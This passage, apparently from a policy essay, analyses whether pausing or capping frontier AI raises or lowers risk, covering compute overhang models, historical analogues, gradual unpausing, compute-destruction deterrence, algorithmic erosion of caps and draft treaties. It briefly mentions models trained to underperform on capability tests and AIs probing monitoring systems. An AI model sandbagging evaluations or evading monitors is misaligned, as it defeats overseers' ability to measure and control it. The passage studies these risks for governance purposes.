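For a 12-month pause at the start, C equals 1. Without the pause, the company would have reached the final level in month 18, when e^(γt₀) is 2.83. Adding C gives 3.83, which corresponds to month 23.2. The company finishes only 5.2 months late because, after the pause, it covers the whole distance in about 11 months instead of 18. It makes up more than half the lost time but does not return to the old trend line.

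Since the company makes the same advances either way, Gan treats their danger, the step hazard, as unchanged. Only state hazard changes, and the change in cumulative hazard is

ΔH = δ h(a) − ∫ₐ¹ h(F) t₀′(F) × C / (e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

where h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F and t₀′(F) is the time per unit of capability without a pause. The first term is the danger of keeping the current model for δ months. The integral is the danger the company avoids by spending less time at each later level. For a 12-month pause at the start, the fraction inside it, which is the proportion of the usual time saved, falls from a half just after the pause to about a quarter at the end.

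In the scenario, this pause increases cumulative hazard by 0.028 while the company waits and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. This reduction comes entirely from the overhang, which is usually an argument against pausing. Without growth in compute, the pause would only add the 0.028.

The reduction in risk changes little with the starting date, but the risk added by waiting increases as models become more dangerous. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the overall risk. When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months, the early pause lowers the probability by only 2.30 points, and the two are equal for a pause that starts at month 30.

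This is why a pause can do better than a constant limit on capability research, which always adds risk if researchers learn nothing. A constant limit slows the company at every level, including the most dangerous, while an early pause delays it only where the danger is lowest. If every model were equally dangerous, any such pause would raise the risk, because the company would take longer overall.

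The calculation leaves out the harm that most worried Belrose. Gan's equations imply that the company crosses the upper half of the capability range in about 2.1 months after the pause, compared with 2.9 months without one. Researchers therefore lose more than three weeks with the strongest models, but the calculation doesn't count this loss because it assumes that they learn nothing anyway. The loss is also small because the company crosses the upper half so quickly in this scenario, even without a pause. If crossing it normally took years, researchers could lose much more time to a jump.

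### If danger rises faster than speed

The result also depends on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed, which makes step hazard per month proportional to the speed of progress. Gan acknowledges that if faster progress makes each advance more dangerous, rapid catch-up after a pause could add risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the danger per month as proportional to speed^ζ, so the danger per unit of progress is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the danger of a given advance. When ζ is 2, moving twice as fast doubles that danger, and when ζ is below 1, moving faster reduces it.

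Gan does not calculate these cases, but they can be worked out from the scenario's equations. Suppose ζ is 2, the danger at full speed stays as before and researchers still learn nothing. The faster climb after a 12-month pause at the start then adds about 0.29 of step hazard, which outweighs the net reduction of 0.17 that the pause would otherwise bring. The probability of catastrophe rises by nearly 3 points instead of falling by almost 5. The pause leaves the probability unchanged when ζ is about 1.6.

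Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It is probably above 1 if a fixed number of testers must examine every new model, or if companies need to see how one model fails in use before they can safely build the next. It may be lower if the same protections cover many advances at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from biological experiments by the same proportion however many are under way. Every laboratory, by contrast, needs its own safety equipment. For AI, stronger defences against cyberattacks would work like wastewater monitoring, while testing each new model is more like equipping each laboratory.

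Learning by researchers during the pause could matter more than ζ. The 12-month pause from which Gan inferred the productivity of safety research removes about 0.875 of cumulative hazard without any growth in compute. That is three times the 0.29 that a ζ of 2 would add. So in this scenario, an overhang would make an early pause harmful only if researchers learned much less than that, or if danger rose even more steeply with speed.

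## Evidence of jumps after past pauses, and ways to end a pause gradually

No government has paused frontier AI, so evidence about what happens after a pause has to come from other technologies. The widest search for such evidence is Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023). It examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found one partial example of a jump after a pause.

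### The search for past examples

AI Impacts looked for the kind of jump that critics predict for AI. In such a jump, a technology stops improving while an important input, such as engines for vehicles, keeps getting better. The technology then quickly returns to its old trend.

A past pause is relevant evidence only if something outside the technology caused it, such as a war or a law. Progress can also stall because existing designs have reached their limits, then leap ahead when engineers find a better one, but such cases don't show what happens when a government lifts a ban. Fibre-optic cables are excluded for this reason, although their progress followed almost exactly the pattern of a pause and then a jump. It paused because the fourth generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, while most generations needed only one.

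The graphs came from the Performance Curve Database and an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress. The database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. The project added 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many others had pauses followed by similar or slower growth.

The search also covered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while American industry in general became much more efficient and other countries kept making alcohol. Production costs might therefore have dropped sharply when the ban ended. AI Impacts could not find comparable cost figures, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that prices collapsed.

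AI Impacts' search found only one partial match in several hundred graphs, which shows that rapid catch-up is not a common pattern. The search cannot show how often catch-up follows a ban, because only technologies that a war or a law interrupted can test that, and AI Impacts does not say how many of those there were.

### Land speed records and warships

The partial match is the land speed record, the fastest speed any vehicle has reached on the ground. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. It rose again in 1947, but significant progress did not resume until 1963.

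Engines had improved enormously in the meantime. The armed forces had jet engines first, and private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years. They nearly reached the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, someone might have built a jet car sooner and made the rise more gradual.

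The limits on warships between the world wars look like a closer parallel to an AI treaty. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers largely stopped building battleships, and a later treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. Aircraft improved greatly during those years, which made aircraft carriers far more useful. The United States then built ten battleships and more than a hundred carriers, most of them small. By one set of figures, its navy's total tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

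But those figures are unreliable, because they mix warships with supply ships and in places seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. They also show a jump only for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, even though the treaty had bound several other great powers too. The war more likely caused the American jump, since the United States would have built many ships to fight Japan with or without the treaty. An AI pause that ended because of a conflict might likewise be followed by a rush, even if few spare chips had built up.

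### Whether AI is a special case

A reader's comment on the AI Impacts site gives the main objection to drawing lessons from these cases. Most technologies advance only as fast as research into them, so a pause in that research leaves nothing to catch up with. But compute may be what limits AI progress, and it will keep getting cheaper even if frontier development pauses.

The land speed record supports this objection. It was the one case in which progress sped up after an outside pause, and engine power was the main limit on a car's speed. If compute limits AI in the same way, AI progress may also speed up after a pause.

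But the record-breakers bought so few engines that their absence didn't affect jet engine makers. AI, by contrast, is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. AI Impacts therefore expects chips to improve more slowly during an AI pause than they would without one.

### Whether chip production would continue

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

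Frontier developers also use a good part of their own compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models in 2025, or about 60% and 40% of the total. The accounts behind Gan's estimate suggest that at least 73% of one company's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all five developers divided their compute in one of these two ways, their research and training used at most about 30 to 37% of the world's AI compute. Most of the present demand for chips would therefore remain during a pause in frontier training.

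That could change within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, their combined share of the world's compute grows from 20% to about 80% within five years. The later a pause comes, the more chip makers will depend on the companies it affects.

Those companies might still have the money to keep buying. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from customers who pay by the amount of text and other data its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its compute costs were 58% of revenue, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). If customers kept paying for existing models during a pause, that income would more than cover the company's current compute costs.

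Paying for growth is much harder. Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it can keep these promises only if revenue grows a lot or investors provide the money. A pause would threaten both, because customers would have less reason to spend more each year on models that had stopped improving, and investors might doubt that the pause would ever end.

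AI Impacts thinks such doubts would be reasonable, because governments rarely lift restrictions completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules have never returned to what they were before it. If investors expected something similar for AI, they would withdraw their money quickly. Researchers would leave more slowly but would be harder to win back.

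The stock of chips would probably still grow during a pause, though more slowly. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, so it could fall sharply and still add a lot of compute.

### Ending a pause in steps

A government can prevent much of the jump at the end of a pause by raising the limit on training compute gradually. Suppose a pause ends when companies have 16 times as much compute as they did at the start. If the government removes the limit all at once, the next training run could be 16 times as large as the last. If it doubles the limit every three months, runs take a year to grow that much, and researchers can test the models from each step before the next.

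Companies would keep buying chips during that year, so the overhang would last longer. If their compute doubles every six months, the gap shrinks by two doublings a year, because the limit doubles four times a year. The limit starts four doublings behind, so it takes two years to catch up.

Better methods can still produce stronger models under a compute limit, so the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* limits capability directly. Under the plan, the United States and China jointly raise a shared ceiling on capability, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Such a ceiling covers gains from any source, but it relies on accurate tests, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately train models to do badly on them. It suggests checks such as giving a model extra training on the tested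 tasks, which should bring out hidden ability.

Another approach is to reserve compute for customers and release it slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, suggested such a rule in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks frontier companies now use perhaps half their compute for research and training, and he would require them to use 80% to serve customers. He roughly guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%.

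Such a rule limits the size of any later jump. If it ended suddenly and companies returned to their earlier split, research would go from 20% to 50% of their compute, a 2.5-fold increase. After a complete pause, research would go from no compute to half of a much larger stock. The minimum share for safety research that the AI Futures Project proposes would also keep those chips out of a rush to advance capabilities while the rule lasted. The group proposes adjusting the shares based on the measured pace of capability gains, so a regulator could loosen the limits a few percentage points at a time.

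Companies could try to get around a customer share by disguising research as customer service. For example, an outside firm could pay to use a company's model, generate training data with it and sell the data back to the company. To prevent this, the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and auditors with wide access would check that they complied.

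### If an agreement collapses

All these arrangements fail if the rules collapse before their planned end. Arms agreements often collapse early, although national laws tend to last. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026.

Plan A is particularly exposed to a collapse because it slows improvements in software while letting compute grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. That is about fivefold growth a year until 2033, so the cap of one doubling a year fits only the period after that. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly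 improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The plan proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which gives each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and would use both. Under the first, American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. Under the second, each country would build its new data centres near its rival, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each could seize the other's sites without attacking its home territory. Staff would probably destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands, which would work equally well.

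Forethought doubts that this would work. A country would have to detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, before the intelligence explosion finished or the cheating country copied its new models to a safe place. The cheating country might also use millions of expert-level AIs to find weaknesses in the monitoring system.

Even a country that detected cheating in time might choose not to act. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike would also discourage a country from punishing cheating. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own.

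China would also end up further behind. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has less than twice as much compute as China. But each country keeps a reserve that its rival cannot destroy, equal to the compute it had before the agreement, and the American reserve is ten times as large as China's. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

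Kokotajlo accepts that destroying compute would be hugely expensive and thinks it should be, because otherwise countries might threaten it over tariffs. He expects a country to do it only to prevent something even worse, and he concedes that if the danger seemed modest, other countries might let a rival go ahead. He still prefers that outcome to having no agreement, because the world would have gained several slower years to prepare. But a country facing a secret intelligence explosion might have only days to decide how dangerous it was. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically, which would prevent hesitation but make a false alarm enormously expensive.

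The risk added by a collapse depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of causing human extinction, speeding it up could barely increase the risk. If the risk was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could increase the risk greatly.

### Limiting the number of chips

Forethought leans instead towards banning new AI compute and new chip factories, then letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Far fewer chips would then be available for a rush if the agreement failed. A government could also correct a mistake more easily, since allowing more data centres later is simpler than destroying existing ones.

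The main drawback is that more compute may be a safer source of capability than new methods. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text, but if compute is limited, they may turn to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Better software is also easier to steal than chips and more useful to a secret project.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2026 would limit compute only in the United States. It would stop the construction of data centres and restrict chip exports. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so progress would continue for a time, but they would have less new computing power later.

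In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that even people whose main concern is catastrophic risk should oppose the bill. He argues that compute, money and researchers would eventually regroup in countries beyond the reach of American law. Export controls would not prevent this, because supply chains can move and other countries could pool the chips they already have. Only an international treaty could solve the problem, but a single country that refused to join could become a haven for AI development.

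Supporters of a pause often agree that it needs a treaty. Leicht replies that Congress would probably pass a national ban first, because politicians would want a success before an election and a treaty would take much longer. Leicht also thinks today's situation is unusually safe, since new methods have tended to arrive as soon as there was enough compute to use them, leaving little or no overhang.

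This objection is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against a joint ban like Forethought's. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and according to Astral Codex Ten, all of them are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. If both governments controlled what those factories sold, a country that stayed out of the agreement would struggle to buy enough chips to become a haven.

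## Whether algorithms keep improving when training compute is capped

Even if governments stopped all growth in training compute, AI could keep improving through better methods. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A compute cap limits only physical compute, so the best model a developer can legally train keeps getting stronger as methods become more efficient.

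### How a fixed cap erodes

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every d months. After t months, a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken 2^(t/d) times as much compute on the day the cap began. A capability that first needed k times the permitted compute therefore comes within the cap after

t = d × log₂(k)

For example, a government might believe that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and cap training at 10^25 to leave a margin, so k is 10. Developers can then legally build such a model after about 27 months if efficiency doubles every 8 months, or after about 53 months if it doubles every 16.

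| Doubling time of efficiency | Months until k = 3 comes within the cap | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| 8 months | 13 | 27 | 53 |
| 11 months | 17 | 37 | 73 |
| 16 months | 25 | 53 | 106 |

A stricter cap gains less time than one might expect. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, lowering the cap from a tenth to a hundredth of the dangerous level cuts permitted compute by 90% but delays the dangerous model by only another 27 months.

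A regulator can offset improvements in algorithms by lowering the compute cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's compute thresholds without a vote of the full Parliament. But each reduction brings smaller computers under the rules, and there are many more of those to monitor.

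If better algorithms only erode the effect of a compute cap, the cap becomes less useful but not harmful, since developers without a cap would have those algorithms and more compute too. A cap could add risk if improvements accumulated unused and then took effect together, or if the cap pushed research towards methods that are more dangerous or harder to control.

### Algorithmic overhang

An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better methods that developers have not yet used at full scale. It builds up most easily when the cap is below the training compute of existing models. Suppose the best models took 10^26 FLOP to train before a cap of 10^25 FLOP took effect, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months. For the first 27 months, no new model trained under the cap beats the old ones, so progress seems to have stopped, even though methods become ten times as efficient over that period.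 If the cap then ends, a developer can train at 10^26 FLOP again and get ten times the effective compute of the old frontier without more chips.

Any growth in the number of chips multiplies this jump. If methods kept improving at the same rate, they would be 8 times as efficient after a complete two-year pause in training. If companies also had 16 times as much compute, as in the steepest case described earlier, their effective compute could rise 128-fold.

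A cap at or above the size of existing models leaves fewer improvements unused, because developers can apply most of them as they arrive. The exceptions are methods that help mainly in training runs larger than the cap allows. A regulator who measured efficiency only in capped models would miss much of the value of these methods and underestimate how much capabilities would jump once the cap was lifted. The size of an algorithmic overhang therefore depends partly on how much the benefits of new methods grow with scale.

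### How fast methods have improved

The 8-month doubling time comes from an influential 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where gains in algorithmic efficiency came from. They took a small modern language model, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes they tested had improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over a model from before 2017, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates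 for improvements they did not test, the total gain at this small scale stayed under 100-fold.

Much of the rest appeared at larger scales. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was introduced in 2017 and largely replaced an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach's team extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that the transformer's advantage grew to about 350-fold.

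The team could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or a doubling about every 11 months. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs grow. Some of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may therefore result from steadily growing compute, and a cap would stop that part.

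By one estimate, algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient over a decade at a fixed scale of 10^16 FLOP. Efficiency would then double about every 28 months, and it would take almost eight years to use up a tenfold margin. But the caps under discussion are around a hundred million times larger. At that scale, a new design that was as large an advance as the transformer could have the same effect as hundreds of times more compute, almost at once. Progress under such a cap might therefore be slow for years and then use up the whole margin in months.

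These estimates rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more, so a small error in the LSTM's trend would greatly change the result. The experiments also did not cover better training data or methods introduced after 2023.

Effective compute is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the concept but warns that new methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. If so, the formula for erosion works best for capabilities that some larger model already has, and capped developers might take longer than it predicts to reach a capability that no model has yet shown.

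### Whether scarce compute slows research or redirects it

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap that covers their experiments might also slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated how much compute researchers used in the experiments that introduced each of 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models.

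Many of the 36 methods needed very little compute. The original work on the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the methods took negligible total compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some required many chips at once for testing. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36.

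However, among methods that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the compute used per method grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap around that level could then slow algorithmic progress. His figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have developed in private.

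Barnett counts every method equally, whereas Gundlach's team finds that two changes, the transformer and the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, produced most of the gains. The transformer is evidence against the view that a cap would hold back research, because it was the most valuable advance and came from experiments that used little compute. The rule is better evidence for that view. Researchers got it wrong in 2020, partly because they had studied models that were too small, and others corrected it with larger ones in 2022. Under a tight cap, such a mistake could last much longer. But the effect of this one was fairly small, since correcting it accounts for only a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

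Scarce compute might also change which methods researchers look for. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and concentrate on AI that needs less compute. This could do more harm than the ordinary algorithmic progress that gradually weakens a cap, because methods for producing dangerous models from few chips would remain available after the cap ended, and people the law can't reach could use them too.

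Chinese developers offer a partial test, because American export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, when some frontier models used 10 to 30 times as much, and V3 performed close to the state of the art. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for the model, although he notes that developers tend to cite their own work. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for the research.

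*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that, in its experiments, methods that work without much compute improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times, but the most valuable advances depended on compute. It predicts that export controls will slow AI progress without preventing it.

Neither paper shows what would happen if everyone faced a cap. DeepSeek could learn from research by better-equipped American companies, and Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models. A worldwide cap would restrict the American companies too, leaving no unrestricted leader to learn from.

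### When AI does the research

The formula for erosion treats the doubling time as fixed, but AI now does a growing share of the research that determines it. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that may show the effect in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity expresses the same measurement on a different scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this measurement as a shared basis for safety standards. Loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or better pretraining methods, so a limit on loss would not erode as a compute cap does.

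For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted trends to OpenAI's pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The figures do not separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute, or show how much of the work AI did.

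gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers a different explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did most of the research at an ordinary pace, and the company then applied it all together in larger training runs.

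If that is right, OpenAI has already had an algorithmic overhang, even though no law caused it. That would be a closer parallel to an AI pause than land speed records or warships. But it is one company's experience, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

The evidence from Anthropic is more direct. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

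Two critics think AI contributed less to Anthropic's speed-up than claimed. One, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. The cause then was probably large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Anthropic may have sped up for the same reason a year later.

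Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have given its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. In this model, ten times as much labour with no extra compute speeds up research about 3.5-fold. If algorithmic efficiency gained as much, its doubling time would fall from 8 months to a little over 2, and a tenfold margin under a cap would last 7 or 8 months instead of 27.

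It is unclear whether extra labour would keep helping that much. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that the most severe bottlenecks can be ruled out because research has already roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of compute for experiments. A shortage could still arise later. He adds that progress might be much slower if many of the best algorithms work only at scales developers have not reached, which would also keep a cap effective for longer than the calculation suggests.

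### Progress that a training cap can miss

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Using the same figures, Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

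Reasoning models perform better because of both reinforcement learning and more computation at run time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the two together help about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, but make the models much more expensive to run. Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress on several measures sped up around the time developers adopted both. It found no speedup on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so the extra gains may depend on how people use the models.

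Better data can help too. Most older collections of web text differ in training efficiency by less than a factor of three, but one newer collection gives a tenfold gain, according to its developers. A cap on training compute also would not limit the production of data that existing models write or grade, because that uses inference.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using an index that combines many capability tests. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best open-weight models. If the same holds for the leading companies, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially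 if a limit led those companies to put all their effort into other methods.

Companies might well keep improving their algorithms when training compute is capped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the drawbacks of a loss limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). As Lorica summarises his argument, developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could spend the time finding better ways to train. Getting more out of reinforcement learning could make a limit harmful, because models of a given capability might be less safe than they would be without the limit. Finding better ways to train would add to the overhang.

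A cap on total training compute can cover reinforcement learning if regulators count every stage of training, but it would still miss better algorithms and extra computation at run time. A limit on how low a model's loss may go covers better pretraining algorithms but misses everything developers do after pretraining. Developers could also evade it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

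### Adding limits on research

One response is to restrict the research as well. The mildest way is to limit the compute that companies spend on it, as Tadepalli favours. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would also do this. In the model Tadepalli uses, cutting research compute by 80% while labour stays the same slows progress by about half, so a tenfold margin that would have lasted 27 months would last about 55. But if AI also increased research labour tenfold, the margin would last only about 15 months. An effective limit would therefore have to cover the chips that run AI researchers as well as those that run their experiments.

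*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. This draft treaty from MIRI would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because many of them were trained with more compute than the main limit allows and anyone can download some of them. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored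 facilities.

Countries would also ban research that advances general-purpose frontier AI or undermines the treaty's inspections. Specialised uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Developers could use only methods on an approved list in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Countries would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find secret research.

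Scher's team calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but gives three reasons for them in this case. The first is that any cap on training compute steadily becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without needing approval. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough, and the team thinks monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

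Their second reason is that progress sometimes comes in leaps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach's team put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models, which strengthens this reason. A leap that large would use up most of a hundredfold margin with little warning. Their third reason is that someone might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute than today's neural networks.

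To respond to such surprises, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the compute limits or the list of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A serious disagreement between them could therefore leave an outdated limit in place.

Scher and colleagues admit several other weaknesses. Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so the thresholds are guesses. Countries would give up useful AI under the treaty, and governments could abuse the powers to track researchers and monitor training, though the team thinks uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Because countries would keep their chips, a country that openly broke the treaty might build superintelligence before others could stop it. The plan also depends on AI continuing to need large training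 runs, and the team already saw reasoning models as a sign that this might change.

The treaty's restrictions focus on training because the team assumed that countries would stop before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once AI can do that work, they write, governments would also have to control how people use it, since it could find more efficient algorithms and make up for the limits on hardware. Enforcing those controls would require much more intrusive inspections. The team thought the treaty would be sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025. By November 2026, METR had concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would probably need the additional controls from the start.

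## Racing and buying chips before a restriction takes effect

A treaty like MIRI's would take months or years to negotiate. Developers would see it coming and could use the time to do as much as possible of what it would forbid. Economists call such responses anticipation effects.

If a government announces a limit on training, or a serious proposal leads companies to expect one, companies hurry to start training runs that will soon be illegal and buy chips that will soon be hard to get. They also stock up on training data, rush to finish data centres, and release models with less testing. When the limit takes effect, the best models are stronger and the stock of chips is larger than they would have been on that date if nobody had proposed a limit. A ban on new data centres that lets existing ones run, like the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, particularly rewards companies that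 finish building in time.

The damage depends on how long the limit lasts. If the rush brings models forward by two months, it barely reduces the delay from a ten-year limit, but it cancels a third of the delay from a six-month pause. During that pause, people are also exposed to more dangerous models than would have existed at its start without the rush. If the limit never takes effect, the rush still brings models forward, and no delay follows to offset it.

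### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2008) argued in *Public policies against global warming* that when owners of oil and coal expect climate policy to tighten, they sell more now and the planet warms faster. He called this the green paradox. An owner can sell a barrel of oil now and invest the money, or sell it later at a higher price. An expected tax reduces what the owner would earn from the later sale, so the owner sells more now. The extra supply makes fuel cheaper, and people burn more of it.

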